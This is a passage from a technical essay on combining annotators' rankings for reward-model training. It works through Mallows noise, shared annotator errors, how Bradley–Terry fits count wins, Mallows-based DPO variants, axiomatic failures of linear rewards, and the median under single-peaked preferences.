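$$\sum_i \ln P(\sigma_i \mid \sigma^*) = -\sum_i w_i\, d(\sigma_i,\sigma^*) - \sum_i \ln Z(\varphi_i), \qquad w_i = -\ln \varphi_i.$$

The last sum does not depend on the true ranking, so the most likely ranking minimises the weighted total distance. The two formulas for the weight agree because φ equals (1 − p)/p.

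Small differences in care can change the result. In the running example, suppose the three annotators who report a, b, c have φ = 0.7 and the two who report b, c, a have φ = 0.5. The three less careful annotators then order neighbouring responses correctly 59% of the time, and the other two do so 67% of the time. The three have a weight of 0.36 each, or 1.07 together, and the two have 0.69 each, or 1.39 together, so the weighted median ranking is b, c, a.

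Once annotators differ in accuracy, the developer can no longer do without knowing φ and has to estimate the annotators' weights, or at least the ratios between them, for example from test questions with known answers. An annotator who gets 16 out of 20 right has an estimated accuracy of 80% and a weight of 1.39. Within one standard error of that accuracy, the weight ranges from 0.90 to 2.09. An annotator with a perfect score would get an infinite weight and overrule everybody else, unless the developer pulls such estimates towards the average.

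The evidence on whether estimated weights help is mixed. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) compared a rule that allows each voter a different accuracy with a plain count of votes on three annotation tasks. The weighted rule was clearly more accurate for identifying animals and languages, especially with many voters, but it did no better for textures. The paper suggests poor estimates of the voters' accuracy as a possible reason. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) found that rough information can still help. Its rules use counts that describe the voters, and they beat plurality voting and the Borda count, which ignore those counts. They still won after the researchers changed every count by up to 50% or replaced a third of them with random numbers.

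### Errors that annotators share

Accuracy weights still assume that annotators err independently. Without independence, the likelihood argument no longer favours any particular rule. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that every voting rule is then a maximum-likelihood estimator for some noise model, since the model can give zero probability to every profile on which the rule would be wrong.

Dependent errors can make a vote look like stronger evidence than it is. With independent errors, the earlier vote of 55 to 45 was 58 times as probable if a was better as it was if b was better. If the votes instead came in blocks of five identical ones, perhaps because annotators discussed the task in small groups, the margin of ten votes would amount to only two independent votes, and the ratio would fall to 2.25.

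An error that the whole pool shares is worse than copying within small groups, which adding more groups can solve. Suppose that one comparison in five contains a trap, such as a polished answer with a factual mistake. If each annotator is right 80% of the time on ordinary comparisons but only 30% on traps, each is right 70% of the time overall.

| Annotators per comparison | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared traps |
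|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

If errors were independent, enough annotators would make the majority almost always right. But with the traps, the majority cannot be right on more than 80% of comparisons, and five annotators already come close to that limit. Adding annotators makes the majority more likely to be wrong on a trap.

A standard formula expresses the same limit. If the correctness of any two annotators' votes has correlation ρ, the share of correct votes among n annotators varies as much as it would among

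$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent annotators. This number never exceeds 1/ρ. In the example ρ is about 0.19, so by this measure a thousand annotators are worth about five.

A bias that annotators share also misleads the median ranking. If everyone who should report a, b, c is swayed by polish, so that their reports centre on b, a, c, their rankings can still fit the Mallows model perfectly, with b, a, c as the centre. The median ranking and modal ranking then both converge to b, a, c. The robustness results don't apply, because they assume that the true ranking is more probable than any other report. Weighting annotators by accuracy makes the error worse if the developer estimates accuracy from agreement with the other annotators, since those who resist the polish will seem less accurate and get less weight.

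*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) looks for voting rules that limit how much even a large group of colluding voters can change the result. Such rules rely on the remaining voters to reveal the truth, so they cannot help when everybody shares a bias. To detect a shared bias, a developer needs evidence from outside the annotator pool, such as a fact-check or annotators with different training.

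### Two groups with different rankings

Now suppose there are two true rankings instead of one. The right order is a, b, c for 60% of annotators and b, c, a for the other 40%. Without noise, the proportions are the same as in the running example, and the median ranking is a, b, c.

Now add Mallows noise with φ = 0.5 to both groups. In the majority group a and b are neighbours, so 2/3 of its members still report a above b. In the minority group they are two places apart, with b ahead, and only 24% report a above b. Over the whole population the share is

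$$0.6 \times 0.667 + 0.4 \times 0.238 = 0.495.$$

A narrow majority now puts b above a. The majorities for a over c (59%) and for b over c (67%) remain, so with enough annotators the median ranking is b, a, c, which neither group holds. b overtakes a because noise weakens a preference between neighbours more than one between responses two places apart. The noise has no bias towards b, and both groups are equally careful. Like the Borda count, majority voting on noisy rankings gives extra influence to people who rank the two responses far apart.

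With a 60/40 split, this reversal happens whenever φ is above 0.38. At φ = 0.5, the larger group needs just over 61% of the population to keep a in first place, and 62.5% is enough at any level of noise below pure chance. The majority for b over a is so small, however, that a sample of a thousand annotators would still favour a about 38% of the time. With five annotators, the order of a and b is close to a coin toss.

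A developer could avoid the reversal by removing the noise before combining the groups. If each annotator ranked the responses on several occasions, the median of each person's rankings would approach their true ranking, and the median across people would again be a, b, c. Pooling all the reports at once does not prevent the reversal, however many annotators there are.

Another approach is to fit a mixture of Mallows models, in which each group k has its own share s_k, centre and dispersion:

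$$P(\sigma) = \sum_k s_k\, \frac{\varphi_k^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma_k^*)}}{Z(\varphi_k)}.$$

Complete rankings contain evidence of the two groups, as the expected reports at φ = 0.5 show.

| Reported ranking | Majority group | Minority group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 38.1% | 9.5% | 26.7% |
| b, c, a | 9.5% | 38.1% | 21.0% |
| b, a, c | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| a, c, b | 19.0% | 4.8% | 13.3% |
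| c, b, a | 4.8% | 19.0% | 10.5% |
| c, a, b | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If everyone shared the centre b, a, c, that ranking would be the most common report. Instead it comes third, behind the true rankings of the two groups. A mixture model can use this pattern to estimate each group's centre and share, but the developer must still decide what to do about a 60/40 disagreement.

Weighting annotators by accuracy would settle the disagreement in an indefensible way. Suppose there is no noise and the developer estimates each annotator's accuracy from agreement with the median ranking a, b, c. The minority agrees with that ranking on only one of the three pairs, so its estimated accuracy is 1/3 and its weight is negative. The developer would then count the sincere preferences of 40% of the annotators as evidence for the opposite.

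The developer can see the pattern in the table only by keeping whole rankings. The pairwise shares alone show a near tie between a and b and clear majorities for both over c. Annotators who all held the ranking b, a, c but found a and b hard to tell apart would produce much the same shares.

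## Does training a reward model on pairwise labels amount to taking a median?

A typical entry in a preference dataset has a prompt, two responses and one annotator's choice between them, so most of these datasets contain no rankings to take a median of.

With two responses, there is only one pair to reverse. The normalizing constant of the Mallows model is then 1 + φ, and each annotator errs with probability φ/(1 + φ), whatever the two responses are. This is one third at φ = 0.5. The total Kendall distance from the ranking a, b to the annotators' reports is the number of annotators who chose b, so the median ranking is the majority's choice. With three labels at φ = 0.5, the majority is right 74% of the time. With one label, there is nothing to combine, and the median is that label, which is right 67% of the time.

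A single reward model must fit all the labels, so it still has to resolve the disagreement. Suppose 1,000 annotators each label a different prompt, choosing between a short and a long answer, and 600 choose the short one. A model that could score each prompt's answers independently would copy each label, and so repeat the opinion of the one annotator who saw that prompt. A model that can only detect length has to give the short answer the same lead in score on every prompt. The Bradley–Terry fit sets this lead at about 0.41, because σ(0.41) ≈ 0.6, so the short answer scores higher on all 1,000 prompts. This is a majority vote across prompts, and it pools the labels of comparisons that the model treats as similar.

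### Bradley–Terry counts wins

To compare this kind of training with the median ranking, suppose that n annotators each compare every pair of responses, and that the model can give each response any score. If W_i is the number of comparisons that response i won, setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r_i to zero gives

$$W_i = n\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of wins for i under the fitted model. If i has a higher score than k, the model gives i a better chance than k of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating k. So i must have more wins than k. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses by total wins, which is the Borda order. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace this result to a 2009 paper on the Borda count.

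In the running example, three annotators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. This gives b 7 pairwise wins, a 6 and c 2. With c's score fixed at zero, the fitted scores are 1.55 for b and 1.24 for a, so the reward model ranks b first, while the median ranking puts a first.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
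| b over c | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the direction of the first pair wrong, but it matches each response's total. For example, the shares for response a add up to 120% in both columns.

The number of comparisons has to be the same for each pair. If the developer collected the comparison of a and b more than twice as often as the other two, and the annotators split in the same proportions, the reward model would rank a first. The median ranking would be a, b, c either way, because the extra comparisons enlarge a majority without changing which option it prefers.

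When each pair has exactly one label and the labels contain no cycle, ranking responses by their number of wins does match every "majority", though each majority is then just one person's label. The best response has won all its comparisons, the next has lost one, and so on. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a result of this kind by Xiao and colleagues.

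The two noise models give different results for a and b because they make mistakes likely on different pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, annotators make more mistakes when the responses are close in score. They pick the worse response 45% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2, and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. A unanimous vote is therefore evidence of a wide gap, and the five votes for b over c raise b's score. Under the two-response Mallows model, annotators make mistakes at the same rate on every pair, so a unanimous vote makes the direction more certain but gives no information about the gap. Each label that a ranking contradicts lowers the probability of the data by the same factor φ, so the most likely ranking is again the median ranking, here a, b, c.

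A developer could in principle train a reward model to contradict as few labels as possible. However, the number of contradicted labels changes only when two responses swap places in the model's ranking, so its gradient with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The Bradley–Terry loss is smooth, which is a practical reason to use it whatever the developer believes about annotators.

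### Putting a Mallows model into the loss

Some researchers have built smooth losses from Mallows models. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference labels directly. Let π be the language model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of it from before training, y_w the response that the annotator chose for the prompt x, and y_l the one they rejected. DPO gives a response y the score

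$$f(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where the constant β controls how far π can move from π_ref. If h = f(y_w) − f(y_l) is the chosen response's lead, the loss is −log σ(h), so DPO is a Bradley–Terry fit in which the language model's own probabilities supply the scores.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, object that this treats every prompt alike, although people agree far more about the answer to 1 + 1 than about the best American city to live in. They give each prompt its own dispersion φ(x). One version of their method assumes a Mallows model in which distance is the sum of the squared differences in position, and its loss is

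$$-\log\sigma\big(-2\log\varphi(x)\cdot h\big).$$

At φ(x) ≈ 0.61, the factor in front of h is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's. At φ(x) = 0.9, the factor is 0.21, so a label on a divisive prompt has little effect on training. At φ(x) = 0.1, the factor is 4.6, so a label has a large effect at first but almost none once h reaches 1, because the model then already gives the chosen response a 99% chance of winning.

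The other version uses the Kendall distance. In a full Mallows ranking, the probability that an annotator orders two responses correctly when they are s places apart is

$$g(s) = \frac{s+1}{1-\varphi^{\,s+1}} - \frac{s}{1-\varphi^{\,s}}, \qquad s>0.$$

For s = 1, this simplifies to 1/(1 + φ), as in the two-response case. Chen and colleagues replace s with h and minimise −log g(h), where g(−s) = 1 − g(s). The formula applies to whole numbers of places, and extending it to all real numbers creates a jump at h = 0. When φ is 0.5, the jump is from 44% to 56%.

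With one label per prompt, nobody can estimate φ(x) from disagreement between annotators. Chen and colleagues estimate it from the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, which is zero when the model gives one word all the probability and highest when all words are equally likely. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, this method gives low dispersion to a question about the capital of Kentucky and high dispersion to one about getting over a fear. That ordering is sensible, but a model's uncertainty about wording differs from people's disagreement about quality. Entropy can be high for an apology that everyone would like, because there are many ways to phrase it, and low for a political answer that divides readers.

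They tested the method on synthetic choice problems, on controlled text generation, and on two language models, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They report clear advantages over DPO. Adding the method to other training methods for Llama 3 raised the win rate, corrected for answer length, by nearly 2%.

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, start from a different complaint. Developers often have a choice from several responses, or a list of the best few, and cut it down to pairs. Their method, ranked choice preference optimization, fits the whole choice at once. One version uses a Mallows model with a distance called the reverse major index. If an annotator picks y_w from a set S, and f is the same score as in DPO, the loss is

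$$-\log\varphi(x)\sum_{y\in S\setminus\{y_w\}}\sigma\big(f(y)-f(y_w)\big).$$

Each term is close to 1 if the model scores y well above the annotator's choice and close to 0 if it scores y well below it. The sum is a smooth approximation to the number of responses that the model rates above the chosen one. It rests on a simple error model in which annotators pick the second-best response φ times as often as the best, and the third-best φ² times as often as the best. For three responses and φ = 0.5, they pick the best 57% of the time, the second-best 29% and the third-best 14%. For two responses, the model reduces to a constant error rate of φ/(1 + φ).

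When annotators give a ranked list, the reverse major index compares only neighbours in that list. If the response in place i is truly worse than the next one down, this adds |S| − i to the distance, so mistakes near the top add more. The index can put two reports in the opposite order from the Kendall distance. When the truth is a, b, c, the report b, a, c is at distance 2 and the report b, c, a is at distance 1, but their Kendall distances are 1 and 2.

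Tang and Feng trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral) and evaluated them on prompts similar to the training prompts and on two public benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. They report consistent gains over competing methods, and strong results for the Mallows version on both pairs and ranked choices. Better benchmark results are a reason to use a loss, but they are only weak evidence that annotators make errors in the way its noise model assumes. A loss can also improve results by reducing the influence of unreliable labels.

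These methods change the probability that the model assigns to a label. They do not compute a median, because each training example contains one choice or one list, and no step takes several annotators' rankings of the same responses and finds the ranking closest to all of them.

Tang and Feng's loss would lead to the median ranking if several annotators compared every pair of responses to one prompt and the scores could take any values, but preference data rarely meet these conditions. If we add independent Gumbel noise to each score and sort the responses, y lands above y′ with probability σ(f(y) − f(y′)). The pairwise loss summed over all the labels is therefore −log φ(x) times the average total Kendall distance between this random ranking and the annotators' rankings. This average cannot be lower than the median ranking's total, which is the smallest possible. The loss approaches this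 minimum as the scores spread further apart in the median ranking's order, so minimizing it would eventually put a first in the running example.

### Rewards that cannot order responses freely

So far the model could give every response any score. A real reward model calculates the score from features of the response, usually with a final linear step, r(y) = θ · x_y, where x_y is a list of numbers describing the response and θ is a list of weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case where the features are fixed and training adjusts only the weights. They test two requirements. Unanimity (also called Pareto optimality) means that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency means that if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, and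 some weights can produce that ranking, the trained reward model produces it.

The Borda count satisfies unanimity when annotators rank all the responses, so an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit does too. Linear rewards can fail both requirements, even when every annotator ranks all the responses. In a small example of this, two annotators care only about helpfulness, a third cares only about harmlessness, and the reward model takes both features as inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

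| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Place for the two | Place for the third | Wins | Linear Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 80 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.87 |
| b | 30 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.46 |
| c | 21 | 81 | 3 | 1 | 5 | −0.01 |
| d | 20 | 80 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three annotators prefer c to d because c is better on both features. The best linear fit still scores d higher. The fit adds 0.026 for every ten points of helpfulness but subtracts 0.144 for every ten points of harmlessness, even though no annotator wants a harmful answer.

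Responses c and d have almost the same features, so moderate weights give them almost the same score. The weights then mainly determine how far a and b score above them. The split votes fit best if a is about 1.7 times as far above as b. Rewarding a lack of harmlessness gives roughly this ratio, since a is 50 points less harmless than d and b is 30 points less. Rewarding helpfulness would put a much further ahead, since a is 60 points more helpful than d and b only 10. The fit therefore gives less harmless responses higher scores, and c loses score for its extra point of harmlessness. The unanimous vote favors a higher score for c, but its effect is too weak, because a change in the weights that moves a and b a long way hardly moves c relative to d.

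Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with any convex loss that never decreases as the model's error on a pair grows, provided the loss at zero is not already the lowest possible. These conditions cover Bradley–Terry and most standard alternatives. They start with three responses with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly, which puts all the weight on the first feature. They then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of the last one, at (−ε, δε), has slightly less of the first feature and very slightly more of the second. Both groups can prefer this copy to the original, one because it values the second feature highly and the other because it dislikes the first. But the fit still gives nearly all the weight to the first feature, so the copy scores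 lower. The printed proof gives the majority weights of (1, 1), which would make the majority prefer the original. The theorem still holds, because weights of (1, k) with k above 1/δ correct the proof.

Restricting the median ranking to linear rewards does not solve the problem. This rule chooses the weights whose ranking has the smallest total Kendall distance to the annotators' rankings. Ge and colleagues show that it satisfies majority consistency but can still reverse a pair that every annotator orders the same way. In their example, 20 responses fall into one group of two and six groups of three, and no linear reward can order all seven groups as most of the six annotators do. All six agree about the group of two. In each group of three, five annotators agree and one holds the reverse order. Reversing the pair contradicts six judgments, whereas reversing a group of three raises the number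 contradicted from 3 to 15. The restricted median therefore reverses the pair, which the ordinary median ranking would never do when all annotators agree.

Ignoring the size of each majority and using only which response it prefers does not help either. Ge and colleagues construct nine responses, one of which beats each of the others by a majority. Its features are too close to the middle for any linear reward to put it first, so the rule must put another response above it. Whichever response that is, there are five rankings with the same majorities in which all five annotators prefer the middle response to it.

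Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, satisfies both requirements. It gives each response a point for every other response that it beats by a majority (the Copeland score), then fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most points among those that some linear reward can rank there while preserving the places already filled and every unanimous preference. For m responses, this requires solving on the order of m² small optimisation problems. The rule assumes that each annotator's ranking could come from a linear reward. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that satisfies every unanimous preference, in which case the rule returns no ranking.

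### How often does this happen?

The theorem shows that a violation can occur, but not whether violations occur in real data. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) looked for them in the Habermas Machine dataset, where each person in a group of five ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They represented each statement by 768 features and fitted one linear reward to each sample of 500 topics. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences.

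Nasipuri and colleagues compared it with a method that lets each response's score deviate slightly from the linear reward. The adjusted scores must respect unanimous and majority preferences, but where majorities form cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles. It penalises both the deviations and the pairs that the linear part alone gets wrong. With the deviations discarded, the linear part reversed 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the others. The features therefore allow a much better fit to the majorities, and most of Bradley–Terry's reversals must come from its loss or from the way it was optimised. But the comparison favours the new method, because it works directly towards fewer reversals and they were counted on the same rankings used for fitting. The new method is also not a median method, since it tries to reverse as few majorities as possible, whatever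 their size. In simulations with rankings drawn from a Mallows model, its advantage over Bradley–Terry grew as the dispersion increased.

A 22.7% rate of majority reversals is also less alarming than it sounds. A Bradley–Terry fit counts wins, and in the running example it reverses a majority preference even with unrestricted scores. Anyone who thinks strong preferences should count for more than weak ones might accept some of these reversals, but reversing a unanimous preference is harder to defend.

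### Would a larger model help?

For any fixed set of responses, a flexible enough reward model will count wins and respect unanimity. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that no fixed amount of flexibility is enough for every dataset. They give counterexamples for polynomial rewards of any given degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any given width of at least two. The counterexamples need more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree k, the construction uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that the result also holds for transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

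Hollender and Kraiczy also tried changing the data. A comparison between responses with very different features affects the loss more than one between near-copies, which is why the unanimous vote in the four-response example had so little influence. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences in features all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, as long as at least two annotators want different things. Uniform directions alone are not enough. Real data will not meet these conditions exactly, but a developer can at least divide each difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the four-response example, this is enough to make both weights positive and move c above d.

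Majority consistency can still fail with such uniform data, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there. If two groups want different things, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely when its share is 51% and the second completely when the first group's share is 49%. The median ranking makes the same jump. A developer may prefer a reward that moves gradually between the two groups' preferences.

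Richer features raise a different problem, which Dong and colleagues illustrate with a cycle. Two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. If the features do not distinguish a from c, the reward model must give them the same score and cannot represent the preference for c over a. If the features distinguish all three, the model still cannot fit the preferences, because each one requires a score difference of log 2, but the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero.

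Dong and colleagues prove that the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible always splits into an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss arises because the features treat some different responses as the same. The agreement cost arises because no single set of scores matches the pooled preferences among the responses that the features do distinguish. As the features become finer, the embedding loss falls or stays the same, while previously hidden cycles in the preferences appear and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They report this pattern in ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, with the total often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

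Finer features never raise the lowest loss a reward model can reach over the whole population, because the model can ignore them. The theorem does not contradict this. In the cycle, the best reward gives all three responses the same score with either set of features, and its loss is about 0.057 per comparison above the minimum. The finer features only change the name of this excess, from embedding loss to agreement cost. If the total excess rises with the number of features in an experiment, the cause must be in the fitting, such as too little data or limits on the scores the model may give.

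## What does the median gain from single-peaked preferences?

A noise model cannot justify the median when annotators make no mistakes but want different things. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black gave an argument for the median that assumes nothing about errors but requires preferences to be single-peaked.

### Which rankings are single-peaked?

Suppose five answers to a medical question run from the most cautious to the most forthcoming in the order a, b, c, d, e. A ranking is single-peaked on this axis if the annotator, given any two answers on the same side of their favourite, prefers the nearer one. If p is the favourite (the peak) and ◁ means "lies to the left of", the condition is

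$$p \lhd x \lhd y \ \text{ or } \ y \lhd x \lhd p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x \succ y.$$

The ranking c, d, b, a, e is single-peaked, but c, a, b, d, e is not, because b lies between c and a and the annotator ranks it below both. The condition doesn't restrict how an annotator ranks answers on opposite sides of the peak, so one who peaks at c may put a above e or e above a.

Equivalently, a ranking is single-peaked if no response ranks below both a response to its left and one to its right on the axis (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022, *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*). So only the two ends of the axis can come last. Once we remove the last-ranked response, the same holds for the rest, so there are two options for every place except the first. There are therefore 2^(m−1) single-peaked rankings of m responses, or 4 out of 6 for three responses and 256 out of 362,880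 for nine. A developer who knows the axis can learn a whole ranking of nine responses with eight questions, each time asking which of the two outermost remaining responses is worse.

The Condorcet cycle formed by the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b is not single-peaked on any axis, since each of the three responses comes last once.

### Black's theorem

Suppose there are an odd number of annotators, n = 2k + 1, ordered by their peaks along the axis. Let p be the middle peak and x any response to its left. The middle annotator and the k annotators after them all have peaks at p or further right. For each of them, p is either the favourite or lies between x and the favourite, so these k + 1 annotators, a majority, prefer p to x. The same argument with left and right swapped applies to every response to the right of p. The middle peak therefore beats every other response and is the Condorcet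 winner.

If we remove p, the remaining responses still form a single-peaked profile, which has its own Condorcet winner. Repeating this puts all the responses in order, so the majorities contain no cycle and the median ranking follows them. Its top response is the middle peak, so the median ranking and the median peak always agree on the best response when preferences are single-peaked and the number of annotators is odd. The median ranking is also no longer hard to compute. It may still be a ranking that no annotator holds. For example, if three annotators report a, b, c, d; b, c, d, a; and c, b, a, d, the majorities give b, c, a, d.

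With an even number of annotators, there are two middle peaks, and neither they nor any response between them loses a majority vote. If four annotators peak at a, b, d and e, then b, c and d all tie.

Complete rankings also remove the need to know the axis. Suppose again that two annotators peak at a, one at b and two at c. If those who favour a rank the responses a, b, c and those who favour c rank them c, b, a, then a majority prefers b to each of the other two. If those who favour c rank them c, a, b and the one who favours b ranks them b, a, c, then a wins. In both cases the developer can find the winner by counting the majority for each pair. A developer who asks only for favourites cannot tell the two cases apart and has to know the axis.

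### Why exaggerating does not help

Suppose five annotators place their ideal answer at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 (cautious) to 10 (forthcoming). If the developer takes the mean, which is 5, the annotator at 6 can raise it to 5.8 by reporting 10. The median is also 5, but the same exaggeration doesn't change it, because the annotator was already above it. They can move the median only by reporting a number below 5, which moves the result further from 6. The median-peak rule is therefore strategyproof.

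A second argument uses majorities instead of positions. If a is the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers it to any rival b. An annotator who prefers b is not in that majority, so their false report leaves it intact, and b cannot become the Condorcet winner. This argument assumes that there is still a Condorcet winner after the false report. An annotator who can submit any ranking might create a cycle, and the result would then depend on how the developer resolves it. The developer can prevent such cycles by asking annotators only for their peak on a fixed axis.

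Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if annotators may hold any ranking and at least three responses can win, the only strategyproof rules let a single annotator decide.

The median-peak rule no longer protects against misreporting when preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose three responses lie on an axis in the order a, b, c, and each is the favourite of one of three annotators. The third annotator ranks them c, a, b. If everyone reports honestly, the median is b, which the third annotator likes least. By claiming to favour a, they can change the median to a, which they prefer.

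Paid annotators with no stake in the outcome have little reason to do this, but members of the public have more reason when they help decide how a system should treat a political dispute.

### Moulin's theorem and the phantom votes

In 1980 Hervé Moulin worked out every strategyproof rule of this kind. Fix an axis and let n annotators have preferences that are single-peaked on it. A rule is strategyproof, treats all annotators alike and never selects a response when everyone prefers some other one, if and only if it has the form

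$$f = \operatorname{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\ \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}).$$

Here p₁ to pₙ are the annotators' peaks, and the α's are n − 1 extra votes that the developer fixes in advance. Economists call these extra votes phantoms.

Five annotators need four phantoms. If two are at each end of the axis, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median. With three at the cautious end and one at the other, the rule selects the second most cautious peak, so a more forthcoming answer wins only if at least four of the five annotators prefer an answer at least that forthcoming. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, phantoms at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give a result close to the mean. If three annotators are at 0 and two are at 1, this rule selects 0.4, while the ordinary median is 0.

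So strategyproofness alone does not single out the ordinary median. A formula in Narayanan (2021), *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty*, gives 15 different rules for each axis with only three responses and five annotators. The ordinary median stands out because it always selects the Condorcet winner. By contrast, the rule with three phantoms at the cautious end would select a if two annotators peaked at a and three at b, even though the majority prefers b.

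Narayanan gives another reason to prefer the ordinary median when the annotators know the axis and the developer does not. The rule must then give the same result on every axis that fits the same rankings. If the developer considers every axis possible, only the ordinary median remains, at least when there are four or more responses. The mechanism in the proof is hardly practical, because annotators report the axis themselves, and if two or more dissent, whoever names the largest integer gets their favourite response.

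Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, arrive at the ordinary median without considering strategic annotators. They study rules that may select several responses, and they impose two requirements. First, because the developer knows only the peak of each ranking, the rule must also select any response that would beat a selected one by a majority under some single-peaked rankings with those peaks. Second, moving the most extreme peaks must not change the result while the centre stays the same. For an odd number of annotators, the ordinary median is the only rule that meets both requirements and never selects a response when everyone prefers another.

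None of these theorems needs a noise model. They don't assume a true ranking, an error rate, or that annotators form their opinions independently. Even if all the annotators took their views from the same newspaper, the middle peak would still be the Condorcet winner. But the theorems do not show that the middle peak is correct, and choosing it, like taking the median ranking, can give a 51% majority everything it wants.

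### Mallows noise breaks the pattern

A developer can't safely claim both that the median is the most likely truth and that it is a fair and strategyproof choice, because the Mallows model gives every ranking a positive probability, including rankings that violate single-peakedness. In a large enough profile, some annotators will almost certainly report such rankings.

With three responses, a profile is single-peaked on some axis exactly when at least one response never comes last, because that response can go in the middle. Let the true ranking be a, b, c and let φ be 0.5. An annotator then puts c last with probability 4/7, b with probability 2/7 and a with probability 1/7. The probability that n annotators leave at least one response out of last place is

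$$\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^n-\left(\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^n-\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^n-\left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^n.$$

| Annotators | Single-peaked on some axis | Single-peaked on the axis a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 36% |
| 5 | 60% | 19% |
| 10 | 25% | 3% |
| 30 | 1% | under 0.01% |

Single-peaked reports become rarer as lists get longer. With nine responses at the same dispersion, only about one report in 62 is single-peaked on an axis that matches the true ranking.

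The annotators' real preferences could be single-peaked even when their noisy reports are not. But the developer has only the reports, and Black's theorem does not apply to them. A large Mallows profile still has a Condorcet winner, the truly best response, but the median-peak rule may not find it.

Suppose the true ranking and the axis are both a, b, c. Under the Mallows model, an annotator puts a first with probability 1/(1 + φ + φ²). In a large crowd, the middle peak is a only if that probability exceeds one half, which requires φ + φ² < 1, or φ below about 0.618. At φ = 0.7, 46% of annotators peak at a, 32% at b and 22% at c, so the middle peak is b. But 59% of annotators put a above b, and the median ranking of a large crowd is a, b, c.

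Adding annotators makes the error more likely. At φ = 0.7, the median-peak rule correctly selects a with probability 42% for five annotators, 19% for 101 and 0.3% for 1,001. The rule fails because a lies at the end of the axis, so every mistake about the favourite moves the peak in the same direction. If the true ranking were b, a, c, mistakes would move the peak in both directions, and the median peak of a large group would be b at any φ below 1. With nine responses whose true ranking matches the axis, the rule fails once φ is only slightly above 0.5.

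### Putting the noise in the peak

One repair is to assume that annotators misjudge where the ideal response lies, then rank everything else consistently around the mistaken peak. Every report is then single-peaked, however large the crowd. Let t be the ideal's true position on a numerical scale, and suppose an annotator reports a peak at pᵢ with probability proportional to e^(−β|pᵢ − t|), where a larger β means less noise. If annotators err independently, the likelihood is again highest where the total distance to the reported peaks is smallest, which on a numerical scale is at their median. The median peak is therefore both the Condorcet winner of the reports and the maximum-likelihood estimate of t. Nakada and Yoshimura credit a more general result, for exponential errors in any space with distances, to a 2013 paper by Pivato.

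This derivation requires the probabilities to have the same normalizing constant for every t, which holds on a scale without ends but not on a short axis. Suppose again that the responses are a, b and c, and that each step away from the truth multiplies the probability by q. If the true ideal is a, annotators peak at a, b and c in the proportions 1 to q to q². These are the same proportions as under Mallows noise, so the middle peak is again not a when q is above 0.618. With a large crowd, maximising the full likelihood, including the constant, would give a, but the resulting estimate would no longer be the median.

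### Nearly single-peaked profiles

Real preference data are rarely exactly single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues report that PrefLib, a widely used library of preference data, contains no single-peaked profile of complete rankings without ties. They survey several ways of measuring how close a profile is to being single-peaked.

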